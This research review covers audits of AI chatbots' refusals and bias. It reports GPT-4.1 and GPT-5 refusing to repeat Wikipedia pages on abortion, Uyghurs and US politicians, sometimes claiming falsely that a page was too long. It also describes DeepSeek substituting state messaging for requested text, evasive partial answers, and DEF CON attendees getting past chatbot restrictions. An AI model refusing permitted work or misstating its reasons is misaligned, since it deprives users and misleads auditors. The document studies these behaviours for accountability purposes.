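GPT-4.1 refused some pages as too long, but length may not have been the real reason. When AI Watchman tried again with only the first 19,000 characters, the model sometimes refused those too. It also refused a page on the persecution of Uyghurs in China as too long, yet it repeated longer pages in more than 380 other cases. Length could still explain some refusals, because the category the model refused most was US political figures, led by Joe Biden, Donald Trump and Kamala Harris, and Wikipedia's pages on such people are often very long. Dai and colleagues can't tell how many of these refusals were about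 politics.

The moderation endpoint had a simpler pattern, in that 81.5% of its flags were for violence. It flagged a page about Biden's family that described the car crash that killed his first wife and daughter. It also flagged the Chinese topics most often for violence, so its 5.2% flag rate on those topics probably doesn't reflect a bias in favor of Chinese censorship.

### Two pages on abortion

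On September 2, 2025, GPT-5's refusal rate for abortion rose from 0% to 20%, the highest it had reached in any category. The model refused to repeat two of the category's ten pages, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion", both of which it had repeated before.

Two pages out of 3,121 change the overall refusal rate by only 0.06 percentage points, so an auditor without a separate abortion category would hardly have seen the change. GPT-5's total refusals rose from 29 in the full run of August 15 to 44 on September 2, but the abortion pages were only a small part of that increase. Someone who saw only the total would have had no reason to examine abortion.

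The small category also makes a false alarm more likely, because language models can give different answers to the same request and AI Watchman normally sends each page only once per run. GPT-4.1's refusal rate for abortion also rose, to 30%, about a week after GPT-5's. To check whether the abortion refusals were due to chance, Dai and colleagues sent four pages to GPT-4.1 100 times each.

| Page | Earlier result | Explicit refusals in 100 attempts |
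|---|---|---|
| "History of abortion" | regularly refused | 100 |
| "Abortion" | newly refused | 88 |
| "Anti-abortion movements" | not refused | 75 |
| "Skilled worker" | not refused | 0 |

In the other 12 attempts with "Abortion", GPT-4.1 did not openly refuse but still failed to repeat the page. The reruns show that its refusals were not isolated. They also show how unreliable a single request can be, because the regular runs had recorded no refusal for "Anti-abortion movements". If a model always has a 75% chance of refusing a page, two successive runs will give different results 37.5% of the time (2 × 0.75 × 0.25), even though the model has not changed.

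Dai and colleagues conclude that refusals on abortion probably increased. The evidence for an increase is weaker than the evidence that refusals were common in September, because nobody had sent the pages 100 times in August. The reruns also used GPT-4.1, while the jump from 0% to 20% was in GPT-5. GPT-5 had been tested in only two earlier runs, one of them incomplete.

The cause is unknown. In the same week, Texas legislators were debating a bill to let private citizens sue people who distribute abortion medication, and they passed it on September 3. OpenAI announced no change to its abortion policy. GPT-5's refusals included the phrase "detailed medical instructions or dosages", which might reflect a general rule about medical risk rather than a reaction to Texas. However, the reasons stated in a refusal aren't reliable evidence of its cause. The dates are also imprecise, because a round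 of requests takes about ten days and AI Watchman records only when each batch finished.

*We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) reports that GPT-5's refusals on abortion returned to their earlier level a week later. The brief rise could reflect a temporary change at OpenAI or chance variation in a category of ten pages. Metaxa, who helped build AI Watchman, and Engler say such data can't prove a cause.

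### Israel and the incomplete run

GPT-4.1's refusal rate for the topic "Israel Global Image" rose from 20% to 60% between August 18 and September 1, 2025, during negotiations over a ceasefire in Gaza. GPT-5 and the moderation endpoint showed no such rise. Dai and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have been responding to outside pressure or testing a change on one model.

There are at most ten pages, so the rise amounts to no more than four extra refusals. If four pages changed from answered to refused and none changed the other way, chance would produce a split that one-sided about one time in eight. Anyone monitoring 421 topics should expect some jumps like this even if no company changes its policy. Dai and colleagues do not report repeating their requests for the Israel pages.

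The August 18 run was also incomplete, with results for only 2,650 of the 3,774 places. Missing pages can change a rate considerably. DeepSeek's overall refusal rate in English rose from 2.5% to 4.7% in a run that covered only 1,480 places. Only seven pages switched between answered and refused across all the runs, so missing pages must have caused most of that increase. If some of the Israel pages were missing on August 18, the 20% might be one page out of five.

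### What a refusal rate leaves out

A model can also fail to do what the user asked without refusing. When Dai and colleagues asked DeepSeek to repeat a passage about Taiwan, it sometimes wrote instead that Taiwan is an "inalienable part of China". GPT-5 might offer a summary, leave out graphic details, or begin repeating a page and stop partway. The refusal rates exclude these responses. The team built classifiers to detect them, but left the classifiers out of the regular runs because checking them took too much work.

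This makes GPT-5's low rate hard to interpret, because OpenAI has been training its models to give safe partial answers instead of refusing. The Future of Free Speech, a research group that has repeated its audit of chatbots, also found that refusals of controversial requests have fallen since 2024, but that some models still redirect users without openly refusing.

The meaning of a refusal also depends on the request. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) looked at whether models take positions on political topics, and its refusal rates are far higher than AI Watchman's:

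| System | Abortion | Catalan independence | Climate change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude | 92% | 96% | 0% |
| Grok | 85% | 70% | 0% |
| DeepSeek | 76% | 35% | 0% |

An auditor who tested only climate change would have concluded that none of these four systems refuses political questions. The abortion figures don't mean that Claude withholds information about abortion 92% of the time. Many people would want a chatbot to explain abortion law without giving its opinion on abortion, so a high refusal rate may be good in this test but bad in AI Watchman's.

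Some models refuse more requests of every kind, so *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) compares refusals of political requests with refusals of other requests. The gap was larger for Chinese models than for American ones, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The paper found better evidence that the Chinese models' refusals depended on the domestic political context. AI Watchman's long list allows a similar comparison, in which DeepSeek's refusal rate on the Chinese topics is about 12 times its overall rate.

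Comparing refusals across governments is also useful. For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), members of the Oversight Board, which reviews moderation decisions by Facebook's owner Meta, asked ten models to write criticism of governments and leaders. Suzor reports in *An Export We Don't Want* that the models were more than twice as likely to refuse to criticize repressive governments, such as Saudi Arabia's or Thailand's, as permissive ones, such as Chile's or Japan's. Pew's topics include few foreign leaders and no Thai or Saudi ones, so AI Watchman would be poorly suited to detecting this difference.

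### The same filters, sorted by identity

Two of AI Watchman's creators, Metaxa and Sorelle Friedler, had earlier worked on *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues, 2024), an audit that sorted texts by identity. The team tested five moderation services, including OpenAI's endpoint, on about 568,000 texts from seven datasets. Most of the texts were online comments and other short posts, and the rest included plots of films and television episodes.

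The researchers labelled texts that related to any of nine groups: men, women, Christians, non-Christians, straight people, LGBT people, White people, non-White people and disabled people. They chose these groups partly because American discrimination law covers the underlying attributes. They then looked only at texts that a filter should allow. For films and television, they mostly relied on age ratings, so they counted it as a mistake if a filter flagged the plot of a film rated suitable for 13-year-olds.

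For services that give a yes-or-no answer, they measured each group's disadvantage as a ratio:

**Speech suppression = share of a group's acceptable texts wrongly flagged / share of all acceptable texts wrongly flagged**

A ratio above 1 means the filter makes mistakes more often with texts about that group than with texts in general. When used as a filter, Anthropic's model Claude wrongly flagged about 8% of the acceptable texts in the newer datasets, which include the film and television plots. It wrongly flagged about 25% of the acceptable texts about men, a ratio of about 3. Men had the highest ratio in several of these tests, possibly because many of the wrongly flagged plots were violent.

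Every service had a ratio above 1 for at least one group, and the worst ratio was often 2 or 3. All five services did badly on texts about non-Christian religions. The reasons for the flags also differed, as the filters tended to associate disability with self-harm, both LGBT and straight people with sexual content, and non-Christian religions with hate. Perspective, a filter from Google's Jigsaw unit, was the least uneven, with a worst ratio of 1.58. Jigsaw has worked on this problem for years, so the errors can probably be reduced.

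AI Watchman could not have revealed the link between disability and self-harm, because none of its 421 topics is about disability. Its topics on Islam, Muslim Americans and Judaism were the most refused religious topics when Dai and colleagues combined the endpoint's results with GPT's to imitate ChatGPT. This fits what Proebsting and colleagues found about non-Christian texts. But about ten encyclopedia pages per topic are too few to measure how the filter treats a group, and they don't include the stories and everyday comments in the earlier audit.

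Proebsting and colleagues had no label for abortion or Israel, and they ran each text only once, so they couldn't have found a change in how the filters treated either subject. When they read samples of the mistakes in the older datasets, 42 of the 50 texts wrongly flagged by OpenAI's endpoint mentioned politics, as did 35 of the 50 wrongly flagged by Claude. The researchers had labelled all the texts by identity but not by subject, so they didn't know how many of the correctly allowed texts were also political, and the counts don't show that the filters wrongly flag political speech more often than other speech. With a label for politics, they could have applied the same formula to it.

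### Other monitors

A few other projects have tracked models' political answers over time. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) put 12,000 questions to a dozen models almost daily and collected 16 million responses, according to Kulp (2025), in *MIT researchers studied 16 million election-related AI responses*. Most of its analysis combines responses from different dates, though, and it leaves a closer study of changes over time to later work.

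*Changing Tunes* tracked models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI for 36 weeks, using 200 questions on 12 political topics. The models stayed mostly neutral but drifted slightly to the right, often when a company released a new version. They also hedged more over time.

Daily repetition makes it easier to separate a real change from chance variation. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) had chatbots score the same items every day for about a month before the November 2026 midterm elections. It measured drift as the average difference between a model's scores for an item on two dates. For most models, scores given 25 days apart differed only slightly more than scores given one day apart, so most of the difference was ordinary day-to-day variation. The exception was Mistral, whose drift on presidential actions rose from 0.67 points to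 about 1.0, mostly because of a single mid-month change to its system. With only one reading before the change and one after, it would have been much harder to distinguish the change from daily variation.

SpeechMap, a volunteer project, monitors refusals by asking models to write controversial texts. It has collected 569,000 responses from 269 models and mainly compares new models as companies release them. Another model judges whether each response is complete, evasive or a denial. In 2026 SpeechMap replaced the judge, GPT-4o, with the cheaper Grok-4.1-fast and used it to rejudge the old responses. About 5% of the judgments changed. The overall share of complete responses barely changed, but the score for Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 34.9% to 29.0%, and the score for Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, rose from 53.7% to 64.3%. If a monitoring project changed judges without rejudging old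 responses, researchers could mistake such differences for changes in the models.

AI Watchman has a similar weakness because it recognises refusals by their wording. GPT-5's refusals differed so much in wording from GPT-4.1's that Dai and colleagues had to write an almost entirely new list of phrases.

SpeechMap also has a case in which the cause of a change is known, which is rare because outside auditors can usually see only the change in a model's answers unless the company tells them what it did. SpeechMap found that Grok-4-fast, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, complied with about 78% of requests, while xAI's models usually scored above 90%. After xAI changed the model's standing instructions, someone from the company asked for a new test. SpeechMap reports that the model's score in reasoning mode rose from 77.5% to 94.1%.

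### The price of repetition

A full AI Watchman run costs about $10 for DeepSeek in both languages, $55 for GPT-4.1 and between $150 and $210 for GPT-5. Running all three models every week for a year would cost $11,180 to $14,300. These figures cover only model usage fees, not the researchers' time.

The annual bill also covers only one request per page. Metaxa and Engler report that researchers need to repeat a request 15 to 25 times for a reliable result. Making each request 20 times would raise the annual bill to between about $224,000 and $286,000 without adding any topics, companies or languages. Even then, the result for one page would be rough. If a model refused a page in 15 of 20 attempts, its true refusal rate could plausibly be from about 55% to 90%.

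Dai and colleagues needed far fewer requests to examine abortion. They requested each page once, and when the results looked suspicious, they repeated four pages 100 times each. This added 400 requests, about a tenth of a full run, but by then it was too late to measure how often GPT-4.1 had refused those pages before. An auditor could avoid this problem by repeating a few categories from the start. Repeating the ten abortion pages 20 times each would take only 200 requests per run, but the auditor would have to choose abortion before seeing any sign of a change.

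## What the public and ordinary users want examined

Experts drew up nearly all of the topic lists described so far, and people outside the field might choose different subjects. Dai and colleagues call the scope of fairness research too narrow, citing a study that asked members of the public about a biased algorithm. However, that study criticises the field for a different failing.

### What Americans thought of a biased hiring tool

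In *Lay Perceptions of Algorithmic Discrimination in the Context of Systemic Injustice*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025) surveyed 716 Americans, about half of them White. All participants read about a company that used an algorithm to score job applicants, and about an investigation that found Black applicants got lower scores than White applicants with similar qualifications.

The story came in six versions. Some participants first read two paragraphs about the long history of discrimination against Black job applicants. The researchers also either left the algorithm unexplained, said that it learns from past human decisions, or said that it learns from those decisions and can repeat their biases.

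On a scale from −3 to 3, participants rated the fairness of the algorithm's scores at −1.41 on average and their trust in it at −1.40. Explaining how it works made almost no difference. The history made no difference on average either, because White participants and everyone else reacted to it in opposite ways:

| Participants | Fairness rating without the history | Fairness rating with the history |
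|---|---|---|
| White | −1.32 | −1.59 |
| All others | −1.56 | −1.17 |

Reading about past discrimination made the non-White participants less critical of an algorithm that discriminates against Black people. Lima and colleagues suggest that a reminder of human recruiters' past bias may have made the algorithm look better by comparison, but they didn't test this.

The experiment can't show which subjects the public wants researchers to study, because it offered only one. Lima and colleagues object that researchers equalise statistics between groups and overlook the injustice that produced the gaps. They don't argue that the field covers too few social issues. For example, a crime-prediction tool might be equally accurate for every racial group, but if the police stop members of one group more often, that group will still suffer more of its mistakes.

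This is a call for deeper study of familiar topics, and the experiment concerns race and hiring in the United States, one of the most familiar combinations. Lima and colleagues ask for later studies of other identities and settings, but they present this as a limitation of their own experiment. The study is therefore not evidence for Dai and colleagues' claim that fairness research neglects social issues, though the claim may be right.

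*Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025), a companion study by the same team, shows why a list chosen by the public would depend on who took part. The researchers asked 1,193 people about algorithms for hiring or for granting bail. Whatever their politics or race, participants approved of an algorithm that treats everyone alike and condemned one that favours historically privileged groups. They disagreed about one that favours historically marginalised groups. In hiring, liberals rated it as highly as the equal-treatment algorithm, while conservatives rated it as poorly as the one favouring privileged groups. The researchers deliberately named no groups, and they attribute part of the disagreement to different beliefs about which groups, if any, are marginalised.

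*A Qualitative Exploration of Perceptions of Algorithmic Fairness* (Woodruff, Fox and colleagues, 2018) reports on workshops and interviews with 44 Americans from communities marginalised by race or class. Most were unfamiliar with algorithmic fairness. Once they learned about it, they connected it with racial injustice, as researchers do, but also with economic inequality, which researchers seldom treat as a fairness problem.

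### A search through everyday life

Alexander and colleagues asked the public more directly in the second half of their November 2026 atlas of everyday decisions. They wanted to look beyond hiring and the few other uses that regulators single out. They drew on the American Time Use Survey, which sorts 465 activities into 17 categories, such as shopping, childcare and government services. The team paired each of 268 activities with race, gender identity and political ideology in turn, for 804 combinations.

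For each combination, GPT-5.4 wrote a situation with two reasonable options. It then played 20 characters from each group, each with a name, background and personality, and chose an option for each character. The team rejected situations that hinted at the attribute being tested, such as a choice between "exploring international foods" and "browsing local products", which could link race with foreignness. Two researchers also tried to guess the attribute from the situations alone.

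The team measured each gap by the demographic parity difference, which is the highest group's rate minus the lowest group's, but groups of 20 can differ a lot by chance. Even if characters of all six races had a 50% chance of choosing each option, the highest and lowest rates would be about 28 percentage points apart on average. The researchers therefore simulated the gaps that chance would produce and kept only those large enough to arise by chance less than 5% of the time.

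The 506 cases they found cover all 17 categories. Some patterns recurred in unrelated situations. Native American and Pacific Islander characters chose formal channels, such as an online booking system, 39.9% of the time, compared with 57.4% for White, Black and Asian characters. Non-binary characters tended to choose privacy. In one case, all 20 made their own name tags instead of taking printed ones, and in another, all 20 walked to a quieter, more distant restroom.

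An AI assistant's small choices can together put a user at a disadvantage. If an assistant assumed that its Native American user preferred informal contact, it might text a plumber instead of asking for a written estimate, and phone a clinic instead of booking online. The user would then have fewer records to rely on in a dispute, and an audit of hiring decisions wouldn't reveal the problem.

### Why 506 is not a rate

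Whenever a situation showed no significant gap, GPT-5.4 got up to three more attempts, and it saw the size and significance of the previous gap before each one. A combination counted as a case if any attempt succeeded, so the result of 506 out of 804 can't show that models are biased in 63% of everyday decisions.

The team also didn't adjust its significance tests for the repeated attempts. Four attempts at the 5% level have an 18.5% chance of producing at least one false alarm, so if every combination had used all four, the team would have found about 149 cases even if the model had treated every group alike.

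Most of the 506 cases are probably not accidents of this kind. When the researchers reran 306 of them, the groups came out in the same order in 92.8% of cases on Gemini 3.8 Flash and 94.1% on Qwen3.8-Max. But the reruns used the same characters, so if the 20 women in a case happened to include several unusually cautious people, all three models would probably produce the same accidental result.

To estimate how common bias is, researchers would have to write the situations in advance, test each one once and report every result, including those without a gap. They would also have to decide how much weight to give each activity, since people order lunch far more often than they attend fishing tournaments.

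### Which cases people put first

The team then showed the same 306 cases to 500 American adults, two at a time, and asked which deserved priority for a review of AI bias. 199 of them made 10 choices each and 301 made 20, for a total of 8,010 choices.

To turn the choices into a ranking, the researchers used a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each case a priority score:

**Chance that people choose case A over case B = e^a / (e^a + e^b)**

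Here a and b are the scores of cases A and B. People choose A 50% of the time if the scores are equal, and about 60% of the time if A's score is 0.4 higher.

Individuals hardly agreed with one another. On pairs that the researchers repeated to measure agreement, participants made the same choice 52.9% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Still, 70 cases scored significantly above or below average (36 above, 34 below), compared with an average of 17 when the researchers shuffled the choices at random. The public therefore had some shared priorities, but the exact order of the other 236 cases means little.

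The size of the gap had little influence on priority. Larger gaps received higher priority only in cases about political ideology, where the correlation was a modest 0.26. For race and gender identity, it was close to zero. Participants cared more about unanimity. A case in which all 20 members of a group made the same choice scored 0.36 higher than otherwise similar cases, probably because it looked like a clear stereotype. Participants also favoured cases with higher stakes, such as those about health. In their written explanations, some said they preferred situations that affect many people. One chose a case about meals over one about childcare because "not everyone has children, everyone eats".

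The category of activity explained only 6.4% of the variation in priority. High-priority cases appeared in 16 of the 17 categories, although the top-ranked case, about socialising before a job interview, concerns work. An auditor who tests only employment, health and education would miss many cases that people wanted reviewed.

Gender identity received the lowest priority of the three attributes, although researchers study gender most. This doesn't prove that the public cares less about sexism, because participants were judging particular situations, and many of those about gender centred on the behaviour of non-binary characters. Participants also had no way to show that they thought an attribute the researchers had left out, such as disability or religion, was more important than all three.

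### When a stereotype seems believable

A weakness of this kind of public review is that participants often took the simulated choices as claims about real people and considered whether they were true. In 28 explanations, participants dismissed a case because the difference seemed realistic.

In one case, female characters were more likely than male ones to set off an outdoor siren when a stranger rang the doorbell. One participant objected that the AI made women seem scared of anyone at the door, but another thought the behaviour "definitely fits" women. In a different case, male characters called caregivers more often than female ones did, and a participant found the numbers suspicious because women are "more attentive to children's needs for sure". Reviewers who think this way will overlook models that repeat stereotypes and report only those that contradict them.

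The name tag case ranked 276th out of 306, even though every non-binary character in it made the same choice, a pattern that usually raised a case's priority. One possible reason is that some participants found it believable that non-binary people would rather make their own tags. Alexander and colleagues can't say for certain why the gender cases ranked low, but they warn against treating the ranking as a measure of harm.

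The participants weren't representative of the country. About 45% were liberal and 23% conservative, and only 88 people gave usable explanations. A non-binary reviewer, for example, might have found the name tags less believable than these participants did. The researchers recommend recording disagreements alongside the ranking and recruiting people from the groups that the cases portray.

### Problems that users found first

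People also examine AI systems without being asked. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos et al., 2021) describes how users notice odd behaviour, tell others about it and test their suspicions together. Its clearest example of a problem experts overlooked comes from a team that made image-captioning software. The team spent many months reducing gender and racial bias, but learned after the release that the software labelled mosques and synagogues as "churches".

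Discovering this required only photographs of a mosque and someone who knew what it was. Shen and colleagues argue that auditors may lack the background to recognise a problem, and that people use products in ways their makers don't foresee.

Users have also found problems in the categories that experts do check. In 2020, a Twitter user posted a picture of himself and a Black colleague, and the site's automatic cropping tool cut the colleague out of the preview. Other users tried their own pictures and found that the tool tended to favour White faces. Twitter had tested the tool for racial bias before using it, but missed the problem because its tests hadn't reproduced what people would do with the tool.

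Other complaints had nothing to do with identity, so a comparison of men and women would not reveal them. Small business owners investigated whether Yelp's review filter worked against firms that didn't buy advertising on the site. Booking.com users examined its rating system after hotel scores didn't match their expectations.

These are successful cases that the researchers selected, so they can't show how often users find what experts miss. Several of the people who started the investigations were researchers themselves. Many of the best-known cases concern race, gender or sexuality, including Google Photos labelling Black people as "gorillas" and YouTube withholding advertising income from LGBTQ+ videos.

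A survey of Italians suggests that ordinary users focus on many of the same issues as experts. In *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025), 39.5% of people who used generative AI said they had encountered errors or bias in a chatbot's answers. Asked for details, 55 users described gender and racial bias, such as pictures of managers as handsome middle-aged men and of teachers as young blond women. The question was about errors and stereotypes, which may have discouraged complaints about political bias. People may also look for the kinds of bias they have read about, which are the kinds researchers and journalists already study.

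### A contest with few restrictions

*Hey GPT, Can You be More Racist?* (Guo, Narayanan Venkit et al., 2024) describes a competition at Pennsylvania State University in which 52 students and staff submitted 75 prompts that had drawn a biased answer from an AI tool. The researchers sorted the prompts they could reproduce into eight types of bias. Four were the familiar categories of gender, race and religion (counted as one), age, and disability. The other four were language, history, culture and politics.

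Standard lists rarely cover some of the additional types of bias. Models guessed that dialect speakers lived in one-bedroom homes and that speakers of the standard language had four bedrooms. Models also justified wars that Western countries had started and favoured a Democratic candidate over a Republican one. The last two are biases about public issues, which a model could show to every user alike. So when people can define bias for themselves, some look beyond the treatment of groups. But Guo and colleagues note that many entries repeated stereotypes about jobs and crime that researchers had known about for years.

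The results are also weaker than they look. The team reproduced 53 of the 66 prompts it retested, or 80%, but it counted a prompt as reproduced if any one of nine models met the standard. For prompts with two options, a model met the standard if it chose the same option at least 15 times out of 20. If all nine models chose at random, at least one would do this about a third of the time. A consistent choice also isn't always unfair. One participant complained that a model preferred to give a data analysis job to a language model instead of a student, which might be a sensible decision.

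### Prizes for finding bias

Some organisations pay outsiders to look for bias, much as software companies pay people who report security flaws. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (Kucenko, Dennler and He, 2025) found five such programmes, all run by American organisations, in a search covering 2017 to 2024.

Twitter held the first algorithmic bias bounty in 2021, after its own study confirmed that its image-cropping tool treated people unequally. It released the code and asked entrants to find harms "beyond what we identified ourselves", though the users who had first complained about the tool received nothing. The organisers later highlighted entries on biases beyond race and gender, and HotHardware's *Twitter Image Crop Algorithm Shows Racial, Age And Body Type Biases* names two of these, age and body type, in its title.

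In 2024, the US Department of Defense offered $24,000 in prizes for finding bias in a language model. The winner, Keith Hoodlet, found that the model discriminated against pregnant women. It also tended to assume that senior officers were men and often answered "yes, sir!" An audit that compared only men with women could easily miss the bias against pregnant women, because most women aren't pregnant at any given time.

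The organisers' rules help determine which topics competitors examine. The Department of Defense asked about legally protected groups, so a competitor had little reason to submit an example of a slanted essay on immigration. The non-profit Humane Intelligence held a separate contest on false statements, including political misinformation, which is closer to an audit of social issues. At DEF CON, a hackers' conference, more than 2,000 people attacked chatbots from several companies. According to *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), they found ways around the models' restrictions and got instructions for illegal acts.

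Prizes can also steer people away from small groups. Twitter gave more points for harms that affected more users, and the Algorithmic Justice League, a campaign group, objected that this discourages the search for harms to groups such as transgender people. *An Algorithmic Framework for Bias Bounties* (2022) proposes a more automatic system that has the same difficulty. A competitor submits a group for which a model performs badly, together with a better model for that group. The organiser checks the improvement on data the competitor hasn't seen, which helps separate real problems from cherry-picked examples, then adds the fix to the original model.

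The competitor can describe any group the data allow, so nobody has to list the groups in advance. But the prize can depend on the size of the group as well as the improvement. Suppose a fix cuts a model's error rate for a group from 30% to 10%. If the group makes up 5% of the population, the overall error rate falls by one percentage point. If it makes up 0.5%, the overall rate falls by a tenth of a point, so a prize based on overall improvement would be a tenth as large, even though each member benefits just as much.

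Four of the five programmes were open to the public, but Kucenko and colleagues found that most winners had technical backgrounds. They recommend contests that don't require programming. Participants in a workshop on queer people's views of bounties worried that reporting a harm might reveal someone's sexuality against their will.

### What users can add to a topic list

Public input works best as a source of suggestions that auditors then test. A complaint that software mislabelled one mosque can't show how often it makes that mistake, but it gives an auditor a reason to collect 500 pictures of religious buildings and find out. One good report is enough to prompt a test, whereas a problem that affects few people can get too few votes to be examined. Auditors can also let individuals apply their own standards. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* describes IndieLabel, a tool that has a user label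 a small sample of a model's outputs and then predicts how that user would judge the rest.

People can report only what they notice, though. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (2026) points out that existing audits mostly capture harms that people experience as unpleasant. An applicant who gets no interview doesn't see how the hiring tool scored other applicants, and a user may be satisfied with a cheerful but inferior answer. Finding these harms requires controlled comparisons, which experts already make.

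Users can more easily find problems with social issues, because they can see a refusal or a one-sided essay without knowing what anyone else received. But to notice what an answer leaves out, they need to know the subject well. One participant in the Pennsylvania contest had a master's degree in religious studies and looked for bias by asking about religion. Someone using a chatbot to learn about an unfamiliar policy is much less likely to spot a missing argument. None of these studies asked the public which issues an audit should cover, so we don't know whether people would put gun policy ahead of hiring.
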